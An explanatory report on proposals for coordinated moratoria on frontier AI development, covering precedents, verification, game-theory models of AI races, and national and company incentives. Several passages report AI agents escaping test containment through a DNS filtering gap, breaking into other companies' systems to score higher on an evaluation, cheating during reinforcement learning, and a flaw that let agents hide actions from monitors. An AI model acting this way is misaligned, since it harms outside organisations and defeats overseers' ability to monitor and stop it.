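# Coordinated moratoria on frontier AI development: precedents, enforcement and the risk of authoritarian abuse

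## What a coordinated moratorium is, and what it is not

A coordinated moratorium on frontier AI development is an agreement among several companies or states to stop a defined part of that work for a fixed period or until a stated condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Calls for such a halt became widely known in 2023. In 2026, two leading developers paused some of their own training after their models broke into outside computer systems. That same year, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow the whole field, and two members of the US Congress unveiled a bill to stop the most advanced work. No coordinated moratorium on frontier AI has yet taken effect.

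### How developers build frontier models

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs trillions of fragments of text (tokens) through the network. The network predicts each next token, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably carry out tasks.

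Developers then use reinforcement learning, which *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes as trial and error to maximise a reward. For example, the model attempts a programming problem, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which has sometimes included cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, both traced their models' 2026 break-ins partly to the environments in which they ran this kind of training.

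Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which would have stood near the frontier in 2024, therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that analysts often use as a unit of account, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second and in practice sustains perhaps 40% of that. One chip would need almost 3,000 years. Sixteen thousand of them would finish in about two months, provided they could exchange results constantly, which is why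 developers pack them into data centres with very fast internal networks. Training on this scale is expensive and hard to hide, and many proposals for limiting it rest on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one server with eight chips can run the model in the example, though serving millions of users takes many such servers. An agreement could therefore stop training and leave the AI services that people already use running. But training and inference overlap, because in reinforcement learning the model produces its attempts by inference, and a developer may run a lot of it during training.

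Few organisations work at this scale. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The case for slowing frontier AI development grew stronger in 2026 because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model writes training code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets the results. The resulting better model does the same work faster, and the cycle repeats. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of that year, mainly for this reason. He also worries about an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped an internal test and attacked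 the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

### The parts of a moratorium

A complete coordinated moratorium has five elements:

- An activity that stops. The description has to be close enough for an outsider to tell whether someone is doing it. "No training run above 10^27 FLOP" passes that test, and "no dangerous AI" fails it.
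- Parties, at least two of them, each of which accepts the limit on the understanding that the others do too.
- An end, which may be a date or an exit condition, meaning an event or finding that ends or relaxes the moratorium.
- Verification, the means by which the parties check that the others keep the agreement.
- A consequence for a party that breaks it.

Suppose that the main American and Chinese developers agreed to start no training run above 10^27 FLOP for twelve months, to let inspectors read their data centres' usage records, and to cut off the supply of new chips to any developer that cheated. That arrangement would have all five elements. Without the inspectors and the penalty, it would still be a moratorium in the ordinary sense, since the parties would have agreed to stop, but each would have to trust the others to comply. The activity, the parties and the end determine whether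 an arrangement counts as a coordinated moratorium, while verification and consequences affect whether it would last.

Several other forms of restraint go under the same names in public debate, "pause" above all.

A unilateral pause is one that a single developer or state undertakes regardless of what others do. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pauses came in the same summer and for much the same reason, but neither company tied its pause to the other's, and each could resume when it liked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI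 employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Pacing, Adler's word, means slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve without stopping development. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align their models (make them behave as their developers intend) and safeguard them, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He says explicitly that he does not mean a halt to training or technical progress. Unlike pacing, a moratorium on training requires all parties to stop training, at least above the agreed line.

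A red line is a ban on one specified use or behaviour of AI, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It can be permanent without burdening anyone much, because all other development remains allowed. A company can respect it while training the largest model in the world.

A licensing rule lets developers proceed if their conduct or safeguards satisfy a regulator, whereas a moratorium stops careful and careless developers alike. A state with authority over the applicants can also impose licensing without an agreement among equals.

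The categories overlap. A speed limit of zero is a moratorium, and a licensing office that never grants a licence in effect imposes one. A ban with no exit condition is better described as a prohibition, although people who want one often present it as a moratorium that will end once scientists have made the technology safe.

### Five cases

The idea came to general notice in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The leading developers went on training. On paper the proposal comes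 close to the full definition, but its weak point was the threshold. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute went into GPT-4, so nobody outside the company could have said whether a given training run would cross the threshold, and the letter set out no method of checking.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because there was nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for research on the models themselves. It is a weaker objection to the pause the signatories wanted, because they meant to use the time to write shared safety protocols and have independent experts audit them, and developers could have done much of that with weak models.

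In September 2026 OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. On 20 September the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI said that work would resume once it had validated its fixes and finished further adversarial testing. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used the pause to have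 teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI repaired them, and training resumed on 1 October.

So the stop covered a defined activity, had an exit condition and lasted eleven days. OpenAI was the only party, so it decided for itself when it had met the condition, and no one else could have held it to a stricter reading. Outside checking of the company's systems was still at an early stage. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

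The failed shutdown matters for any larger agreement because a party can only promise to stop what it is able to stop. OpenAI described its repairs in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news summary of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The system works through the inference infrastructure, so it does not depend on each researcher remembering to write a stop function into a program. It is part of OpenAI's shutdown capacity, meaning the legal, organisational and technical ability to stop AI training or switch off services in use. OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, was still building the technical part of that capacity in autumn 2026.

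The July employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is different because its signatories did not commit to stopping anything. It was signed by 1,386 staff of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They argue that society may need "the option to buy time", that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier development as a whole. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those technical and governmental tools. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

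In terms of the definition, the signatories were asking for the means of verification and enforcement before any agreement that would use them. That order is sensible, since the 2023 letter failed partly for lack of a way to check compliance. But it also meant that a chief executive who wants a full halt and one who never expects to slow down could both sign, so the 1,386 signatures are weak evidence of support for a moratorium. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, signed with the caution that the plan works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

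A national law can supply much of what the companies' own pauses lack. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines what this report calls a prohibition, a moratorium with an exit condition, and a licensing rule. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, defined as any system that surpasses humans in cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had put safety rules in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

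The pause would work much like a coordinated moratorium among American companies, since all of them would stop together and each would know that the law bound its rivals, but internationally it would be a unilateral pause by the United States. The definition of superintelligence is another difficulty, because developers usually measure a model's capabilities after training it, and a prohibition has to apply before training. The bill was unlikely to pass when it was unveiled. Republicans controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Donald Trump had resisted calls for more oversight.

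Trump's own answer came six days later. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that he had that day ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

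- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company fixes what they find

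The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though it leaves room for laws later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord brought several rivals into one agreement with outside audit, which is more than any of the other cases achieved. But they agreed on how to keep building, and none of them has to stop or slow anything. None of the signatories is Chinese.

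| Case | Activity stopped | Parties | End | Checking | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training beyond GPT-4 (a request) | All laboratories (a request) | At least six months | Demanded, with no method | None, though governments were to step in if laboratories did not |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI | Validated fixes and further tests | By OpenAI itself | None |
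| *Pacing the Frontier* | None | None | None | Asks for the tools | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence; the most advanced development | Developers under US law | None for the ban; new federal rules for the pause | A new federal department | Up to 20 years in prison |
| White House accord | None | Six companies | None | Internal teams, outside auditors, boards | Moral only |

No row is complete. The closest to a complete example is a draft treaty on superintelligence, which no state has adopted. A later section examines it.

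### Levels of international agreement

States could agree to many measures short of a moratorium. Amodei proposes to pace frontier AI development in three steps, which need not come strictly in order: embedding evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He describes several levels of ambition for the last step, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises.

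He thinks the most feasible is a red line, meaning a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. The United States and China would give up little by agreeing to one, since neither gains much from a chatbot that helps terrorists.

It would be harder to get the United States and its adversaries to test models before release for risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. Whether that amounts to international licensing depends on whether a developer may still release a model that fails. If so, the parties would be doing little more than sharing information.

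A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is harder still. Amodei argues that a country that slows from extremely fast to merely rather fast progress gives up little strategic advantage and may gain a lot of safety. He compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles, which limited the possible destruction and left each side its deterrent. This is a good comparison for motive, because each side kept what it most needed. It is weaker for measurement, because inspectors can count missiles but have no agreed unit for the speed at which AI improves itself. The parties would have to invent one, then see enough of each other's research to apply it.

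A full pause is the far end of the scale and the only level that would be a coordinated moratorium on development as such. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first (discussed in the next section), the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His outline for American legislation therefore omits a pause and relies on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

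These objections do not all apply to the same kind of halt. The fear that an authoritarian state will develop advanced AI first is an objection to stopping alone or only with allies. A moratorium that also bound China, with checks that worked, would answer it, and the dispute would then be about whether such checks are possible. The loss of benefits is an objection to any halt, however many states join, and the loss grows the longer the halt lasts. The belief that developers can build AI safely is a technical judgement, which people who favour a moratorium mostly reject, at least for systems well beyond today's. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, said in a statement reported by Fortune that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

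Some of Amodei's critics want no slowdown at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both publicly agreed with his September essay within hours of its publication. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who by contrast read the essay as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". His suspicion applies to moratoria as much as to pacing, because a rule that stops everyone at the same moment keeps the leading company ahead, and the companies already ahead are the best placed to help write it.

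## Why developers and states do not stop alone

Most people who want frontier AI development to stop want everyone to stop together, because they doubt that one company or country would achieve much by stopping alone. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Further development of frontier AI is dangerous.
2. Extra time would reduce the danger.
3. A single actor that stops buys little time.
4. It is possible to bring the others to stop as well.

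People who see no danger, or who think more time would not help, have no reason to want any halt. Those who think stopping alone would gain plenty of time should prefer a unilateral pause, which needs no treaty. If other developers and states will never stop, a coordinated moratorium is impossible, however desirable.

### Whether development is dangerous and time would help

Much of the recent evidence of danger comes from the developers' own tests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, in July's attack on Hugging Face, were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

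The damage was small, so the case for danger depends on later models being far more capable and still having the same fault. The economics blog Noahpinion separates three claims in the *Pacing the Frontier* statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good answer to those risks. A critic can accept one claim and reject the next. For example, AI might automate most research and still improve at a rate that engineers can follow.

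The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, responds to critics of restraint who admit that the danger is realistic. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, then a person who rules out restraint is in effect planning to die in those scenarios. This is a good argument for having the means to stop, but it does not settle when to use them.

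Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. In his September essay, he estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers spend it on alignment. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, and Carlsmith expects AI systems to do much of the work. If he is right, a moratorium that switched off the capable models would halt the research it was meant to make time for.

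Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a ban, doubt that people can solve the problem at their present level of intelligence. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence first, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade if it requires changing biological brains. So people who agree that time would help can still disagree about whether they need one year or twenty, and a twenty-year agreement would be much more demanding.

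### A two-player example

A small example shows why a developer might race even if it would rather everyone stopped. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to stop or race. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both stop and 1 if both race. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

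If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by stopping. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement with inspections can change the outcome. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability p and that the penalty costs the cheat F. Cheating on a partner who complies then yields 4 − pF on average, while complying yields 3. The agreement deters cheating only if

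p × F > 1

With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 2. With a 10% chance, it has to exceed 10.

False alarms limit how far harsh penalties can make up for poor detection. If inspectors wrongly punish an honest party with probability q, complying yields 3 − qF, and deterrence requires (p − q) × F > 1. Honest parties must also prefer the agreement to an open race, which yields 1, so qF must stay below 2. With p at 50% and q at 5%, any penalty between about 2.2 and 40 meets both conditions. No penalty deters cheating if inspectors punish honest and dishonest parties equally often.

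Now suppose that racing may cause an AI disaster that destroys the racer itself, so a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4. A then does better by stopping if B stops, since 3 beats 2, but still does better by racing if B races. Let x be the probability that B stops. Stopping gives A an average of 3x, and racing gives 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x. Stopping is better for A whenever x is above 50%.

This game is called a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each player prefers to comply if it is sure the other will, so inspections serve mainly to reassure each side about the other, which is easier than deterring a party that gains by cheating.

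Axios calls the AI companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith thinks the label may make the problem look harder than it is, and gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise it shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival shapes the order. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order lies somewhere between the two. A country that expects its rival to rush therefore has reason to rush too, but if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

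Whether that extra risk outweighs the prize depends on how bad the rival's world would be. If extinction is worth 0, a government's own order 1 and its rival's order v, and the compromise lies halfway between the two orders, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Restraint is better if v is above about 0.11. On these numbers, a government should break a working agreement only if it thinks a world run by its rival is worth less than about a ninth of a world run by itself. Some people do think that, which is one reason arguments about authoritarian AI are so influential.

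Carlsmith's example assumes that both sides believe in the danger. He warns that a government that does not believe in it may race whatever the others do, and may not even want everyone to slow down. Inspections would not help, because such a government would never join an agreement to slow down.

Formal work on races to advanced AI is divided on whether self-interested players would stop. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a large enough advantage from being first makes players race no matter how big the shared catastrophe would be, a result it calls a fatalistic equilibrium. The intuition is that a player who expects its rival to go ahead anyway faces the catastrophe whether or not it waits. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The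 disagreement is largely about how much a player would gain or lose by racing alone, which nobody has measured.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of how much safety competing teams will give up to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

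A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team was already going to win with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

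s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which all teams know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
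|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the race becomes more dangerous with more rivals and more enmity between them. It becomes safer as skill matters more, relative to recklessness, in deciding who wins. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its precautions if it sees a rival close behind.

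The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that only being first matters, that each team chooses its safety level once and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) observes, that a disaster hurts every team equally. Some team always builds the AI, so nobody in the model can stop. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which looks doubtful after 2026. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The model explains well why rivals who value safety may still skimp on it, but it is a poor guide to whether an agreement to stop would hold.

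A newer model is more useful for that question because its players can slow down, stop and react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously, from a complete stop to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is a fraction of that maximum. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

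Racing at full speed, rather than advancing only as fast as safety does, adds (1 − g) × (α − β) to each firm's profit growth. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is higher than that, both firms would do better at the slower pace. For example, if joint racing raises profits by 20% a year (α − β = 0.2) and safety advances at half the maximum speed (g = 0.5), the threshold is a disaster risk of about 10% a year.

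The firms may still fail to restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither firm gains by abandoning alone. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium, even though the firms care only about profit and no government compels them. This result is encouraging, but it requires both firms to know the risk and agree on it, which real developers do not.

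Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The finding that ignorance is safest comes from a model in which teams choose only once, so learning that the race is close can only make them more reckless. Here, firms keep watching each other and can respond to a breach, so each has less to gain from one. A moratorium with inspections is much more like this repeated interaction than a single choice.

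### How much time the American lead could buy

A developer that is ahead can slow down without falling behind, but only until its lead is gone. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A developer could also drop out of the race and put its staff to work on safety research for everyone, but those still racing would continue to create the risk.

Amodei applies this reasoning to countries and argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. In October, Parrack still put the American lead in research at a few months. Both estimates are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment, so by his reasoning democracies cannot get that time unless they lengthen their lead or get China to slow down too. He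 recommends both, combining talks with export controls on chips.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks). It says that supporters of such a race want to slow their competitors and never slow down themselves. Amodei shares only the aim of slowing competitors. Chinese officials can reasonably ask why they should restrain their developers for the sake of a partner that is also trying to restrict their supply of chips.

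Several writers think the American advantage should be measured by compute rather than by the lead over China. Parrack considers compute the main American advantage, at about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, since extra chips speed up research less than proportionally. It could therefore give up some of its lead, match China's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security or deployment. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the proposed safety rules would set the United States back by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. These figures support pacing much better than a full stop, because a laboratory that has halted its research cannot use the extra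 speed.

An American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. In July, Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If so, weaker American models would leave them with less to copy, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists among the benefits of a domestic slowdown. Chinese laboratories also do their own research, which limits this effect, but a seven-month lead could still allow more than seven months of safety work.

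The risk of theft weakens the case for racing to keep a lead. A state that steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) could erase the lead overnight, whether or not anyone slows down, and Parrack does not think the leading laboratories are on course to keep out a determined government. Pacing could give the laboratories time to improve their security.

Opponents of any slowdown often treat the danger of a Chinese lead as obvious, as Leavy (2026) does in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger more asserted than demonstrated. Demonstrating it would require specifying which capabilities China would lead in, for how long, and how a marginally better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.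 The danger depends on whether recursive self-improvement would compound a few months' advantage into a huge one. If it would, being second is disastrous, but otherwise the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei thinks.

### Companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause, even alone, if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. Axios lists the call and the disclosure among the events that led to the July employee statement. Dropping the unilateral commitments while calling for a coordinated pause is consistent if pausing alone would gain little time,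 but it leaves the public with less protection until a coordinated mechanism exists.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they agree more on their criticism of Anthropic than on a remedy. But they point to a real weakness in the company's position, because a developer that believes stopping alone is useless can give the same reason for continuing however dangerous its models become.

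Amodei replies that a company can change an industry by example. In his November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies often then took an interest in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Setting an example probably works for measures such as outside evaluation, which slow a company only a little. It is much less likely to work for a stop, because a rival that also stopped would give up the customers it could otherwise have taken.

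Developers are under commercial pressure to continue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, Karpf notes, while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that competition makes the risks worse and concludes that the industry should not be left to police itself. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so investors' stake extends well beyond the AI companies.

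David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged the laboratories to slow down without the government. The challenge is partly fair, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training for weeks in 2026 and no law prevents a company from pausing for longer. But a company that pauses alone can safely do so only until its nearest rival catches up, and its lead over that rival may be far shorter than the American lead over China. To pause for longer, the companies would have to agree on a slowdown, and American law makes that risky.

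The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay better models, a court might treat the agreement much like a cartel's agreement to limit output. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. It held that the statute does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Companies have more freedom to share safety research and technical standards. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Congress could exempt such coordination from antitrust law, or it could order every developer to slow down, in which case the companies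 would not need an agreement among themselves.

### Governments

States have no common legislature to pass such a law. Xi Jinping called for a global system of AI governance in July 2026, but that call does not commit China to limit its own training. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, sees little chance of an enforceable agreement at present. It argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses. Chatham House expects durable international rules only after a crisis, if at all.

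The point about China is serious, but it applies to one kind of inspection, and later sections examine kinds that reveal less. The point about the United States is weaker because American regulation does not bind Chinese developers, so a government that feared an accident in a Chinese laboratory would have a reason to want a treaty.

In September 2026, while Trump was hosting a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move. A hotline would not slow development, but it could help with the stag hunt problem, because a government that hears of its rival's accidents has better grounds for believing that the rival takes the danger seriously. The two governments moved towards a hotline after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, which fits Chatham House's forecast that cooperation follows trouble.

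World leaders discussed AI at the United Nations that same month, as Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute describes. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

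None of those requests would stop anyone's training. Aguirre, who heads the institute, responded by asking every country to halt the most dangerous work, particularly recursive self-improvement, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The leaders who wanted stronger controls mostly govern countries without frontier developers, but they can close their markets, which gives them some influence over companies abroad.

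Carlsmith cautions against treating any of these refusals as final. Political will could change quickly once AI starts to disrupt people's lives, and governments have made enormous efforts before when they judged the stakes high enough, as the Allies did in the Second World War. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, a government that announces that its rival will certainly race gives the rival a reason to race.

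### Resilience and the cost of delay

Some critics accept that AI is transformative and still see restraint as the wrong priority. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects the world. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They urge governments to reform institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

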